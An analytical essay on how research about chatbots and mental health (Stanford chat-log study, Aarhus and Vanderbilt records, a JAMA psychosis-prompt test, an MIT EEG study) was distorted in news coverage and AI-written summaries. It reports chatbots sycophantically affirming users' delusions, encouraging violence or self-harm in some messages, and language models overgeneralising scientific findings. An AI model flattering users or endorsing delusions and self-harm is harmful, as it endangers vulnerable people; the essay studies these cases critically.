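| Preprint | More than 70% | 33.3% and 17% | 19 users who reported harm |
| Web summary | More than 70% | 33.3% | 19 users who reported harm |
| Singh | Nearly two-thirds | About 10% | 19 chat logs |
| Small | More than 70% | 33% | 19 users who reported harm |
| Awesome Capital | More than 80% | Roughly a third | 19 users who reported harm |
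| Harrison Dupré | More than 70% | 33.3% | 19 users who reported harm |

Some of these differences have likely explanations. Singh's two-thirds, for replies that supported or validated the user, matches the 65% for the single code of praise and encouragement. Her 10% for violence is close to the 9.9% for self-harm, so someone may have swapped the two categories. The 80% in the New York Post's version has no obvious source in the paper.

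A correct figure can also get a misleading label. Small described the sycophantic replies as "insincere flattery", but the team's codes for sycophancy include restating what the user said and offering emotional reassurance, so a reply such as "it sounds like you had a hard day" could count. Small also wrote that chatbots encouraged violence twice as often as they discouraged it. That follows from rates of 33.3% for encouragement and 16.7% for discouragement, but a reporter who used the main text's 17% for encouragement would have found the two about equal.

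Stanford publicized the study a month after the first news stories. The university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which had partly funded the research, published *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026). According to the article, the team studied "19 real conversations", but the actual number was 4,761, about 250 times as many. Stanford University's *When AI relationships trigger ‘delusional spirals’* (2026) reprinted the article on the university's news site and repeated the mistake in a box of key points at the top.

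In other ways the article made the study sound stronger. It said AI amplifies distorted beliefs, "leading some people to take real-world, dangerous actions", which is step 7 on the scale. It said human-chatbot relationships "too often" turn out badly, without mentioning that every participant had reported harm. It left out the paper's main policy recommendation, that general-purpose chatbots shouldn't claim to be sentient or show romantic interest in users. Instead, it reported that lawmakers should treat AI alignment, the training of AI systems to behave as people intend, as a public health issue.

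The article came too late to influence the March coverage, but its wording probably spread afterwards. In its explanation, delusional spirals happen when a person presents a "grandiose, paranoid, or wholly imaginary idea" and the model responds with "affirmation, encouragement". The page description of CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* gives almost the same explanation, with the adjectives in the same order.

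The news outlets kept more caveats than the university did. Harrison Dupré told readers that the 19 people had reported harm themselves, that most had used an unusually sycophantic model, and that the violent and suicidal exchanges were "edge cases". She also reported that the team had too little data to compare models. Singh mentioned that GPT-4o had been discontinued the month before, and included OpenAI's objection that the participants were a small group, selected because they had reported harm, and did not reflect typical use. The objection is correct, and the authors make it too, though OpenAI has an obvious interest in raising it. The company had supported the research with a gift and free access to its models.

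### "Validate suicidal thoughts"

The Financial Times ran the headline "AI chatbots often validate delusions and suicidal thoughts, study finds", according to the press list of SPIRALS, the Stanford group behind the paper. The study did not find that chatbots often tell suicidal people they are right to want to die, though most readers would take the headline to mean that.

In psychotherapy, validating a feeling means acknowledging that it is real and understandable. The team's code, whose title includes the words "not the act", covered replies that validated the feelings behind a user's suicidal thoughts. A reply such as "it's understandable you feel overwhelmed" would meet the definition. The team counted such replies as appropriate and cited research suggesting that talking about suicidal thoughts can help patients. The 66.2% was therefore one of the chatbots' better results, but the headline's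 wording made it look like one of the worst.

The headline is fair about delusions, because chatbots in the logs often endorsed beliefs that could not be true. But it uses "validate" for both delusions and suicidal thoughts, which made two very different kinds of reply sound alike. One commenter on 1vuio0pswjnm7's *AI chatbots often validate delusions and suicidal thoughts, study finds* (2026), a forum post sharing the headline, wrote that chatbots will validate anything on request, including "bad business or political decisions". That reader clearly understood "validate" as "approve".

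Later versions replaced the ambiguous "validate" with clearer words. DevX's *AI Chatbots Are Agreeing With Users Who Express Suicidal Thoughts*, which credits the Financial Times, used "agree". The Logic's headline said chatbots "often encourage" self-harm. OECD's *Stanford Study Finds AI Chatbots Encouraged Self-Harm and Reinforced Delusions* (2026), another software-written entry in its incident monitor, also uses "often". The study found encouragement of self-harm in about seven of 69 messages. Whether one in ten is "often" depends on the stakes, and even one such reply is serious here. But the chatbots discouraged self-harm or gave outside resources almost six times as often as they encouraged it.

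Still, after roughly 29 of the 69 messages, the chatbots neither discouraged self-harm nor gave outside resources within the next three messages. A headline about that failure would have been accurate and alarming. Singh's article was closer to the evidence. She wrote that chatbots usually acknowledged suicidal users' feelings and that "in a small number of cases" they appeared to encourage self-harm.

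DevX also described the wrong kind of study. It reported that "researchers across multiple institutions" had "tested" leading chatbots, and it described users who told the chatbots that they heard voices or that someone was following them. For this study, Moore and his colleagues read existing conversations, mostly with a model that OpenAI had since withdrawn, and sent no prompts of their own. Moore's research from the year before did use simulated users, so DevX may have confused the two, or assumed that a study of chatbots must be a test. It also called the one paper "a wave of new research".

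DevX then noted that ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users and reasoned that even a small percentage of harmful interactions would affect millions of people. The arithmetic is correct, but the study doesn't give the percentage of interactions that are harmful.

### The same cases, twice

The Stanford team writes that it included chat logs from participants whom media outlets had already covered in "widely-distributed stories". Many other participants came from a support group, the Human Line Project, and the team recruited partly through a press feature. The SPIRALS homepage reads, "Have you had a harmful experience with a chatbot?"

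This was a sensible way to find participants, because AI companies rarely share conversation data and few people will give a stranger months of private messages. Severe cases are also easier to find once a newspaper has described them. But journalists had picked some of these cases because they made striking stories, so their choices also shaped the study's sample. When news outlets reported the results, readers could easily mistake them for independent confirmation of the earlier stories.

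Harrison Dupré's article has a milder version of the same problem. She quotes Etienne Brisson, the founder of the Human Line Project, who said that the findings were "consistent with" the 350 cases submitted to his group. This is to be expected because, as she discloses, the group had supplied many of the logs. She adds a case from her own earlier reporting that followed "this pattern", about a man who became psychotic after long conversations with Meta's chatbot. The case is a useful illustration, but it adds little evidence that the pattern is common.

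Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) took the term in their title, *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*, from "recent media reports". They interviewed nine people who said they had been through such an episode. Many of the nine were also among the 19 in the chat-log study, so a reporter who cited the two papers as separate evidence would be counting some people twice.

The loop doesn't make the cases false. The logs are first-hand records, and they contain details that no news story could have supplied.

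### "Your Brain on ChatGPT"

The MIT preprint, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), is about thinking rather than mental illness, but its coverage changed in similar ways, and the researchers publicly objected to some of the changes. They asked 54 adults from universities around Boston to write short essays, 18 with ChatGPT, 18 with a search engine and 18 with no tools. Each person wrote in three sessions while scalp electrodes recorded the brain's electrical activity.

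The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, meaning that signals from different parts of the brain were less closely coordinated. In the first session, 15 of its 18 members failed to quote correctly from their own essays, against two of 18 in each of the other groups. By the third session, the number had fallen to six. Press reports often gave the first-session figure as "83%" and left out the improvement.

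The boldest claim, about lasting effects, rested on only 18 of the 54 participants, who returned for a fourth session months after the first. Nine who had been using ChatGPT now wrote without it, and nine who had been writing unaided now used it. The former ChatGPT users showed weaker brain connectivity than people who had written unaided throughout the first three sessions. The authors took this as a sign of "cognitive debt", a harm that builds up when people let software do their thinking.

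A simpler explanation is that unfamiliarity alone might account for the difference. Kovanovic and Marrone, two education researchers in Australia, pointed out in The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, that the unaided group had practised the task three times, while the former ChatGPT users were doing it unaided for the first time. To rule out unfamiliarity, the study would have needed to let the ChatGPT group write unaided for three sessions as well.

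That article was a careful critique of the study, but its headline was "MIT researchers say using ChatGPT can rot your brain. The truth is a little more complicated". The researchers had not said that ChatGPT can rot your brain. On the project's website, they had answered no to the question of whether chatbots make people "dumber". They had also asked people, especially journalists, not to use words such as "stupid", "brain rot", "harm" and "damage", none of which they had used for their results. In November 2025 the New York Times still discussed the study in an article headlined "How A.I. and Social Media Contribute to 'Brain Rot'".

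Time magazine's headline was more restrained: "ChatGPT May Be Eroding Critical Thinking Skills, According to a New MIT Study". The word "May" puts it at step 5 of the causal-language scale. But the experiment didn't test critical thinking. It measured brain signals, the wording of essays and participants' memory of what they wrote. The headline therefore overstated what the team had measured more than how sure they were, and the scale doesn't measure that kind of overstatement.

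The researchers were partly responsible for the coverage. Nataliya Kosmyna, who led the study, told Time that she had released it before peer review because she feared that some policymaker would soon propose "GPT kindergarten". She added that developing brains were at the highest risk. She may be right, but the experiment could not support that claim because every participant was an adult. The MIT Media Lab, where she works, also promoted the press coverage while the project's website carried a request that reporters tone it down.

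The title probably encouraged people to think of damage. "Your Brain on ChatGPT" recalls an American anti-drug advertisement from 1987 in which a frying egg stood for "your brain on drugs". The subtitle begins "Accumulation of Cognitive Debt", which implies harm that builds up over time and is felt later, but only the fourth session, with nine former users, tested what happened after people stopped using ChatGPT. In their summary the authors also warned of a "likely decrease in learning skills", which is a hedged claim but still one about harm to learning.

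It is hard to say how much the title mattered, because there is no coverage of the same study under a duller title to compare. "Brain rot" was already a popular phrase, and was Oxford University Press's word of the year for 2024, so reporters didn't need MIT to suggest it. An MIT study of a product that hundreds of millions of people use would have attracted attention anyway. My best guess is that the title made damage the natural theme and the press added the cruder words.

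In a comment posted in early 2026, Stankovic, Hirche and colleagues praised the team for starting the research and collecting a valuable dataset, but argued for more conservative interpretations of some findings. They criticised the small sample, the analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in the reporting of results. Much of this was visible in the original preprint, but a reporter on deadline was unlikely to find it in more than 200 pages.

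## How caveats and denominators are lost

Two preprints are too few to show which changes are typical. To find out, researchers have trained software to compare thousands of papers with news stories. The results don't fit the common complaint that journalists make science sound more certain than it is.

### Certainty in bulk

In *Measuring Sentence-Level and Aspect-Level (Un)certainty in Science Communications*, Pei and Jurgens (2021) had trained annotators rate about 2,200 sentences from American news stories and paper abstracts for how certain each one sounded. The annotators also marked what each sentence was certain or uncertain about, such as a number, the probability of an effect or what people should do next. Hedges were only a moderate guide to how certain a sentence sounded overall. For example, "Further research is necessary to understand whether this is a causal relationship" sounds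 uncertain but contains no hedge.

Pei and Jurgens then trained a model on these ratings and ran it on 6,586 findings that appeared both in an abstract and in the news. On average, the news version was less certain. Reporters tended to blur exact numbers with words like "roughly", and they gave advice cautiously even when the abstract was firm. But they also tended to drop the scientists' expressions of doubt, such as "we suspect".

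This conflicts with the Cardiff results less than it seems. The Cardiff coders looked for the strongest causal claim at the top of a story about correlational research, while Pei and Jurgens averaged over all kinds of findings and all parts of a story. Most of the stories in the first Cardiff sample weren't exaggerated either. The matching method may also have missed some of the worst cases, because it paired sentences that shared several words and would have skipped a blunt paraphrase that used none of the paper's vocabulary.

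In *Modeling Information Change in Science Communication with Semantically Matched Paraphrases*, Wright, Pei and colleagues (2022) trained software to recognise the same finding in different words. They matched 1.1 million pairs of sentences from 26,784 news stories and the full text of 12,147 papers. Journalists again played down the certainty and strength of findings from the abstract. But they overstated findings from the limitations section, where scientists usually give reasons to doubt a result.

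Press releases and science magazines stayed closer to the papers than general news outlets did. On Twitter, organisations' accounts stayed closer than verified accounts or those with many followers. But a reporter who explains a result well also has to depart from the paper's wording, so a report that stays less close isn't necessarily less accurate.

Both studies compare only sentences that have a counterpart in the other text, so neither counts caveats that a reporter leaves out. Nor does either count a missing denominator, which is the total number of people, conversations or messages from which the reported cases come. To find such omissions, one has to follow particular figures.

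### Thirty-eight patients out of how many?

The 38 cases of possible harm in the Aarhus study are about 0.07% of the 53,974 patients whose records the researchers searched, and about 30% of the 126 patients whose notes mentioned a chatbot. Harm looks negligible by the first percentage and routine by the second, but neither measures the risk to psychiatric patients who use chatbots.

The 126 patients whose notes mention chatbots are a poor denominator because staff didn't routinely ask about chatbot use. It was noted only if it came up and somebody thought it worth recording, which is probably more likely when something has gone wrong. The notes also included helpful uses. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, reported for PsyPost that some of the 32 patients who had found chatbots helpful had wanted to learn about their symptoms, and that another 20 had used chatbots for practical tasks.

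The larger total covers everyone the service treated between September 2022 and June 2025, including patients who never used a chatbot and perhaps some whose treatment ended before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. The risk to chatbot users is the number of harmed users divided by the number of all users, and nobody knows either number.

If, hypothetically, one patient in five used a chatbot, the 38 cases are 0.35% of about 10,800 users. If staff also recorded only one harmful case in ten, the true number was 380, or 3.5% of users. That is fifty times the 0.07% found by dividing 38 by all patients, so 0.07% is not an upper limit. It isn't a reliable lower limit either, because some of the 38 might have got worse without a chatbot.

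Aarhus University's release gives the number 38 only in a fact box near the end and mentions constructive uses without a number. In her February Futurism story, *Chatbot Use Can Cause Mental Illness to Get Worse, Research Finds*, Harrison Dupré wrote that chatbots appeared to worsen symptoms in "dozens" of patients but gave the helpful cases as 32 out of nearly 54,000. Gioino's Fortune story made much the same lopsided comparison and wrongly described all 32 helpful cases as relief from loneliness.

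Gioino's other claim, that a "very high percentage of case studies" showed chatbots reinforcing delusions and mania, is unsupported whichever denominator is used. Delusions got worse in 11 of the 38 harmful cases, or 29%, and Petrova reports only "a few" cases of worsened mania.

Shorter rewrites lost more. Neuroscience News' *Chatbots Can Worsen Delusions and Mania* put its own summary above the university's text and changed "nearly 54,000" patients to "over 54,000". Digital Watch's *Study warns AI chatbots can reinforce delusions and mania* has the same small error and comparison of chatbots to an echo chamber, so its writer probably worked from that summary.

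| Version | Harmful cases | Helpful cases | Caveat about cause | Caveat about missed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aarhus University | 38, in a fact box | Mentioned, no number | Yes | Yes |
| Petrova | 38 | 32 | Yes | Yes |
| Harrison Dupré | "Dozens" | 32 of nearly 54,000 | Briefly | Yes |
| Gioino | No number | 32 of nearly 54,000 | No | Yes |
| Neuroscience News, own summary | 38 | None | No | Yes |
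| Digital Watch | "Dozens" | Mentioned, no number | No | Yes |

All six versions kept the caveat that the search had missed cases, but three dropped the caveat about cause. The caveat about missed cases suggests that the problem is bigger than the study found, and Østergaard had given reporters a vivid phrase for it, "the tip of the iceberg". The caveat about cause weakens the story, and its wording in the release is drier. Six versions are too few to show whether the effect on the story or the wording mattered more. If the trials of caveats in press releases are a guide to what gets published, reporters had little to gain by cutting the caveat about cause.

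Gioino did keep hedges such as "may" and "appeared to". Software that only counted hedges would have rated her article as fairly careful.

A count from records can also make a problem look too small. Dolan's headline that AI psychosis "appears rare" rests on the 28 patients out of 215,712 at Vanderbilt. The study's preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, reports that only 73 patients had both a diagnosis involving psychosis and a relevant mention of AI in their notes. Of these, 28 had AI psychosis, 17 had neutral interactions with AI, and 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use. Among the 45 whose notes recorded interactions with AI, 62% had AI psychosis. The condition is rare in the hospital's records, but nobody has measured how rare it is among psychotic patients who use chatbots.

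The last group of 28 also shows how keyword searches can overcount cases. People had delusions about new technology long before chatbots, and a researcher who counted every mention of AI and delusions together would have doubled the number of cases.

### "26 times more likely"

In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Shen, Hamati and colleagues tested ChatGPT in August 2025. They wrote 79 messages that a person with psychosis might send and 79 similar messages without psychotic content. In an example from The Washington Times (2026), a woman suspects that a clone has replaced her husband, and ChatGPT answers, "Maybe I can help you spot the clues". In the matching message, a woman wants to confront her husband about a possible affair.

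The team sent each message once to three versions of ChatGPT: GPT-5 Auto, then the default for paying users; GPT-4o, the previous paid default; and the free version. Two clinicians rated each of the 474 replies as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate, without knowing which version had produced it. According to the notes on the team's dataset (2025), the researchers rounded the clinicians' disagreements in ChatGPT's favour.

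The study, published in JAMA Psychiatry in March 2026, is best known for the result that the free version was "26 times more likely" to respond badly to psychotic messages. The 26 is an odds ratio, which NEI's *Chatbots Reinforce Users’ Psychotic Ideations*, a summary for clinicians, correctly reports as "25.84-fold higher odds" of a less appropriate rating. The preprint's abstract says "25.84 times more likely", and its key points round that to 26, so the mistake began with the researchers.

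JAMA Network's official release, *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, is a few sentences long and contains no ratio. But Dolan (2026) put the number in a headline, *ChatGPT’s free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*. He also told readers that an odds ratio "simply describes how much more likely" an event is in one group than in another, which is the definition of a different statistic. Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, repeated the "26 times" wording when Dolan interviewed him.

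How far off it is depends on how often ChatGPT gave poor replies, because odds ratios overstate most when the outcome is common. If *p* is the share of psychotic messages that got a less than fully appropriate reply, the plain ratio of probabilities is:

*p* + 25.84 × (1 − *p*)

| Psychotic messages with a poor reply | Control messages with a poor reply | Plain ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1% | 21 |
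| 50% | 4% | 13 |
| 75% | 10% | 7 |
| 90% | 26% | 3.5 |

These are possible combinations, not the study's results, and they are approximate because the odds ratio comes from a statistical model that uses all three ratings at once. The journal's release describes "high rates" of inappropriate or partially appropriate replies. If "high" means at least half, the free version was at most about 13 times as likely to reply poorly to a psychotic message as to an ordinary one. Neither the abstract nor the release gives the percentage of poor replies to each kind of message. Those two percentages would have been easier to understand than any ratio, and a reporter could calculate them from the team's public file of ratings.

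The number 26 isn't very stable, either. It comes from an analysis of all three versions together, with a 95% confidence interval from 12 to 54. When the team analysed the free version alone, the odds ratio was 43 (95% confidence interval 18 to 113). The Washington Times reported both odds ratios as "times more likely". It also gave 26 as the figure for ChatGPT overall and 43 as the figure for the free version, although both describe the free version. Psychiatric News' *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026) correctly reported "43-fold higher cumulative odds", but one line later it turned GPT-5 Auto's odds ratio of 9 into "nine times the rate".

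Dolan's headline also doesn't say what the free version is being compared with. The free version was more likely to respond badly to psychotic messages than to ordinary ones, but a reader could easily assume the comparison is with the paid version. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site that covered his article, made that mistake and reported that the free version was about 26 times as likely as the paid one to answer inappropriately. The study found a much smaller gap between the two versions. In the same analysis, the odds ratio for GPT-5 Auto was 8.5, about a third of the free version's. TechFeed also named the wrong models, identifying the free version as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

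ChatGPT did badly in this test however one expresses the result. It may do worse in real life, since the test used only single messages and, as Jutla points out, replies tend to deteriorate in long conversations. But the result applies to the August 2025 versions, and Psychiatric News noted at publication that OpenAI had already released at least two more. 404 Media reported on another test, with conversations of up to 116 turns, in which GPT-4o, Grok and Gemini were riskier than the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. A present-tense headline about "ChatGPT" or "AI chatbots" hides such differences.

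### More than a million people a week

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that comes to about 1.2 million people.

Gioino gives the 1.2 million figure without the percentage or the total number of users. She says these people "discuss suicide", a wider category that could include someone worried about a friend. The figure follows a bioethicist's warning that relationships with chatbots become more dangerous the longer they last, so a reader could easily mistake it for a count of victims. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a paper about patients at a German clinic, mentions "over a million users" with signs of severe mental distress. This is probably the same estimate, but the paper omits that it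 was about suicide and covered a single week.

The 1.2 million figure is a weekly count, and many of the same people may appear in the next week's count. Multiplying it by 52 to get a yearly total of 62 million would therefore be meaningless.

Like OpenAI's other figures, this one counts people in distress, not people ChatGPT harmed. In Gioino's article, the psychiatrist Thomas Insel points out that nobody knows how much good these conversations do.

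Suicidal thoughts are also common among people in general. In the US government's 2023 survey on drug use and health, about 5% of adults said they had seriously considered suicide in the past year, and about 1.4% had made a plan. These yearly figures can't be compared directly with a weekly one, because they include people whose crisis lasted only a few days. But if the people who made plans were in that state for an average of five or six weeks of the year, about 0.15% of adults would be planning suicide in any given week, the same share as in OpenAI's estimate.

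The comparison is rough, because the five or six weeks are a guess, ChatGPT's users live all over the world, and many suicidal people would never tell a chatbot. Still, a service with 800 million users could plausibly have numbers like these without having made anyone suicidal. The comparison doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless, because the 1.2 million could easily include thousands of people whom it made worse.

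The Stanford chat logs don't provide a reliable estimate of that number. Chatbots in the logs encouraged self-harm after roughly one suicidal message in ten, and a tenth of 1.2 million would be 120,000 people a week. But the Stanford figure is a share of messages, not people, and it comes from participants selected because they had reported harm.

Small errors also matter a lot when the share is this low. If the software that looks for suicidal planning wrongly flagged one user in a thousand, it would add 800,000 people to the count. The total can also rise because the chatbot has more users, even if the risk stays the same. Jutla gives a more recent figure of 900 million users, and 0.15% of that is 1.35 million, so a headline could report 150,000 more suicidal users even though the share had not changed.

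### When software writes the summary

Many readers now learn about a study from a machine-written summary. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original texts. They looked for overgeneralisation, where a summary omits details that limit a result and so makes a broader claim than the study supports. Most of the models did this even when instructed to be accurate. The three worst, DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B, overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases.

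The software-written entry in the OECD's incident monitor has the same fault. It describes "a study of 54,000 Danish mental health patients" that found chatbots can worsen delusions, mania and suicidal thoughts. The entry's summary omits the 38 cases, so a reader could think the researchers had followed 54,000 chatbot users.

Software can also reproduce an ambiguity in its source. PulseAugur's *Free ChatGPT 26x more likely to mishandle psychosis prompts* credits its summary to Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. The summary correctly says that the free version is more likely than the paid one to respond inappropriately. Under that headline, though, the 26 seems to compare the free version with the paid one, the same misunderstanding as TechFeed's. A test for overgeneralisation might well miss this, because the summary changes what the number compares without broadening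 the claim.

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest testing models for this bias before release and lowering the temperature, a setting that controls how random the wording is. Surprisingly, they also found that newer models tended to overgeneralise more than older ones. But the newest models they tested, such as ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from early 2025, so the trend and the percentages may not hold for the models of late 2026. Even if the best current models do well, the summaries people read might be less accurate, since a site that summarises thousands of articles has a reason to use a cheaper model.

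## Which cases the news selects and how it frames them

Much of the news about chatbot harm begins with a person who died or fell ill and mentions research later, if at all. Journalists use such a person as an exemplar, an individual case that stands for a wider problem. The headline of Michigan Public's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) continues "What her death reveals about AI risks". The story then cites OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning each week, but nobody knows how many of them have much in common with her.

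### Seventy-one articles, 36 cases

Chung and colleagues reviewed which cases reach the news and how reporters describe them. They searched Google News for chatbot terms combined with words such as "psychosis", "suicide" and "hospitalization", using a private browser window so that their browsing history would not affect the results. They screened the first 100 results for each query and found 214 candidate articles. They kept 71 that were in English or French, came from recognised news outlets, and described a specific person whose mental health had worsened around the time of chatbot use. These articles described only 36 cases, because several outlets often covered the same person.

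Two coders read every article and filled in a form, settling disagreements by discussion. They were studying the reporting, so they did not check the stories against medical or court records.

| What the coders recorded | Result |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Suicide death in 35 of 61 articles, psychiatric hospitalisation in 12 |
| Headline tone | Alarmist in 29 of 71, neutral in 16 |
| Type of evidence | Chat logs or screenshots in 34 of 61, family testimony in 8, a lawsuit in 7, police or medical records in 1 |
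| Main cause named | The AI system's behaviour in 45 of 61, the company or its design choices in 8 |
| Another explanation offered | 4 of 71 |
| Crisis resources, such as a helpline | 18 of 71 |
| Call for regulation | 51 of 60 |

The totals vary because the coders left some fields blank.

These cases differ greatly from those in hospital records. In the Aarhus study, the most common harm was a worsened delusion, and the researchers reported no suicides. Hospital records may miss some deaths because psychiatric services don't necessarily hear about all of them, but the difference is large enough to suggest that news outlets choose cases mostly by severity.

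The articles described a man or boy 51 times and a woman or girl eight times, probably because so many of the cases were suicides. In the United States, men account for roughly four in five suicides, so a sample full of suicides would be mostly male even if reporters had no preference.

Four articles offered another explanation, but twelve explicitly reported that the person had a history of mental illness. So some articles mentioned this history without presenting it as a possible cause, and readers could still have drawn the connection.

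### "Alleged"

Chung and colleagues' results give only limited support to their expectation that many articles would use causal language stronger than their evidence. The most common causal word was "alleged", which appeared in 33 of 61 articles. "Contributed to" appeared in 14 and "caused" in five. One of the 34 articles that relied on chat logs used "caused", as did two of the eight that relied on family testimony, but these numbers are too small to show that families push reporters towards stronger wording.

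The word "alleged" shows who made a claim but not how good the evidence is, whereas a scientist uses "may" to show that the answer is unknown. A reporter can accurately write that parents "allege" that ChatGPT led their son to suicide, then devote the whole article to their account. Such an article can present only one explanation while containing very little exaggerated wording, so the causal-language scale would miss this framing problem.

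Alexandre Hudon, the psychiatrist on the team, described the review in The Conversation, and Stuff, a South African technology site, republished his article. He wrote that "many" of the reviewed articles described chatbots as having "contributed to" or even "caused" a decline. Those words appeared in 19 of 61 articles, so "many" is defensible, but he left out that "alleged" was more common than the two combined, which makes the press look less careful than it does in his data.

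The review also overstates its own evidence in places. It warns repeatedly that news reports cannot establish cause, yet it says that chatbots "can become catalysts for psychiatric decompensation" (a serious breakdown), which is step 6 on the scale. It also concludes that severe outcomes "appear rare", although it had no denominator from which to judge rarity.

A more basic mistake is that the abstract describes the 35 suicide deaths as a share of 61 "cases", when 61 is the number of articles with complete coding. There were only 36 cases. A death covered by ten outlets would count ten times. The 57% is therefore the share of articles that concerned suicide, and the share of cases could be well below it. The same problem affects the finding that 19 of 21 articles about minors described a death. All ten articles about Character.AI concerned minors, and they may well describe the same few teenagers.

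The search went back to November 2022, but every article in the sample dates from 16 September 2025 to 19 January 2026. Google News tends to rank recent stories first, so the date of the search probably determined which articles the team found. The first reports of the Setzer and Raine lawsuits are missing because they came earlier. Parents of dead teenagers testified to the US Senate on 16 September, and in November families and former users filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI. The sample therefore reflects press coverage of chatbots during four months of unusually heavy legal and political activity.

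The search terms also made suicide more prominent. Two of the five supplementary queries were "ChatGPT suicide" and "character AI suicide", and an article could qualify only if it described somebody getting worse. So the review cannot show what share of chatbot news is about severe harm, and it would have excluded a story about someone a chatbot had helped. Hudon called the subject "global media", but 61 of the 71 articles came from American or Canadian outlets. That may matter because *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) describes a "cautionary bias" in North American news about AI.

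### What a lawsuit gives a reporter

At least 42 of the 71 articles mentioned a lawsuit. The review reports this as 93% because it counts only those 42 and the three that coders recorded as not mentioning one. Coders left the field blank for the other 26, so the true share could be anywhere from 59% to 96%.

Chung and colleagues offer a plausible reason why the coverage relies more on lawsuits than on medical records. A complaint, the document that opens a lawsuit, provides named people, a sequence of events and often pages of chat transcripts. American reporters can also usually repeat what a court filing alleges without being liable for libel, if their account is fair and accurate. Medical evidence is much harder to obtain because doctors are not allowed to discuss their patients. Privacy rules therefore partly explain why the coverage includes almost no medical records, and reporters could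 not easily have fixed this.

Professional advice also points reporters toward lawsuits. A tip sheet from AHCJ, the American association of health care journalists, begins its story ideas by suggesting that reporters check for new lawsuits and interview the families who filed them. It also recommends asking legal experts whether the claims are sound. Further down, under the heading "Flip the story", it suggests talking to people who find the chatbots helpful.

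Lawsuits also overrepresent the worst outcomes. The family of someone who died can sue for wrongful death, while a person who recovered after two weeks in hospital usually has a weaker claim, and a person whom a chatbot comforted has none. So a newsroom that finds its cases through the courts will report mostly on deaths, even if its reporters aren't looking for sensational stories.

Lawyers write a legal complaint to persuade, much like a press release, and writers covering the case repeat its most striking phrases. *Researchers weigh the use of AI for mental health*, a feature on the Center for Technology and Behavioral Health's website, includes two such details in its account of Adam Raine's death: the phrase "suicide coach" and the claim that ChatGPT had used the word "suicide" 1,275 times, six times as often as he had. The writer attributes both to the family.

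The word count is memorable but hard to interpret, because it rises whether a reply urges a boy to call a suicide helpline or encourages him to kill himself. OpenAI responded in court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Each side cited a count that favoured its case, and neither count shows what the chatbot did when it mattered most. The family's other allegations, about specific replies, are much more serious than the count.

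Some critics think the focus on transcripts hides the rest of a person's life. Miers (2026) argues in *We Need A More Serious Discussion About Suicide And AI Chatbots* that the people in these lawsuits had shown warning signs before they used a chatbot, and that reporters seldom ask why nobody noticed. Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* places the lawsuits in a history of blaming suicides on cyberbullying, then social media, then Amazon and now AI.

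Their point about missing context fits the review's finding that few articles offered another explanation, but it does not show that the chatbots did no harm. A service with hundreds of millions of users will inevitably talk to people who are already at risk, and the lawsuits are about what the chatbots told them. Even if people blamed the wrong technology in the past, the present accusation could still be true. A fair article could describe both the earlier warning signs and the chatbot's replies.

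### Chatbots as helpers

The review covers only stories of harm. *AI as We Describe It* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks more broadly at how people described chatbots and similar systems in health. The researchers collected news stories, research press releases, YouTube and TikTok videos and Reddit posts from December 2022 to December 2024, and used software to classify the 21,773 relevant items.

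The overall tone was positive and became more so over time. News was the most negative of the five channels, though its tone was roughly neutral. The team also distinguished episodic framing, which presents a particular person or event, from thematic framing, which places the subject in a wider social or political context. An item could have both or neither.

| Channel | Items | Episodic | Thematic |
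|---|---|---|---|
| News | 2,254 | 74.9% | 31.5% |
| Research press releases | 634 | 63.5% | 12.7% |
| YouTube | 3,559 | 42.9% | 11.6% |
| TikTok | 3,272 | 61.9% | 7.1% |
| Reddit | 12,054 | 49.8% | 6.2% |

Reporters relied on individual cases more than anyone else, but they were also the most likely to supply context. News stories and press releases concentrated on medical uses such as diagnosis. TikTok and Reddit users talked more about chatbots as therapists (26.5% and 30.7% of items) and as companions (22.7% and 21.4%).

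TikTok and Reddit were also the least likely to mention risks. Only 3.3% of TikTok videos and 6.2% of Reddit posts raised the danger that chatbots might weaken human care. News mentioned risks far more often, but mostly the risk of wrong or biased information. In every channel except YouTube, fewer than 3% of items explained how a chatbot generates its answers. Such an explanation might have helped people understand why a chatbot can agree with a delusion.

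The data end before most of the lawsuits, and Zhou and colleagues lost access to TikTok in August 2024, so the tone may have changed considerably since. The software's risk labels also matched human judgments only moderately well, scoring 0.74 out of a perfect 1. Still, the study helps correct an impression based only on stories about deaths. In the first two years after ChatGPT's release, people who followed health news would have seen chatbots described mainly as a promising medical tool, and people on TikTok might have seen them described as a free therapist.

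### A name for the problem

Reporters adopted "AI psychosis" as a short name for some very different events. Nielsen and Osler list Jaswant Singh Chail and Stein-Erik Soelberg among the best-known examples. Chail set out in 2021 to kill Queen Elizabeth II after his chatbot "girlfriend" had praised the plan. Soelberg killed his mother and himself in 2025 after ChatGPT had reportedly supported his belief that she was poisoning him. Both men held delusional beliefs. The list also includes two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, but the lawsuits over their deaths are mainly about emotional attachment and suicide.

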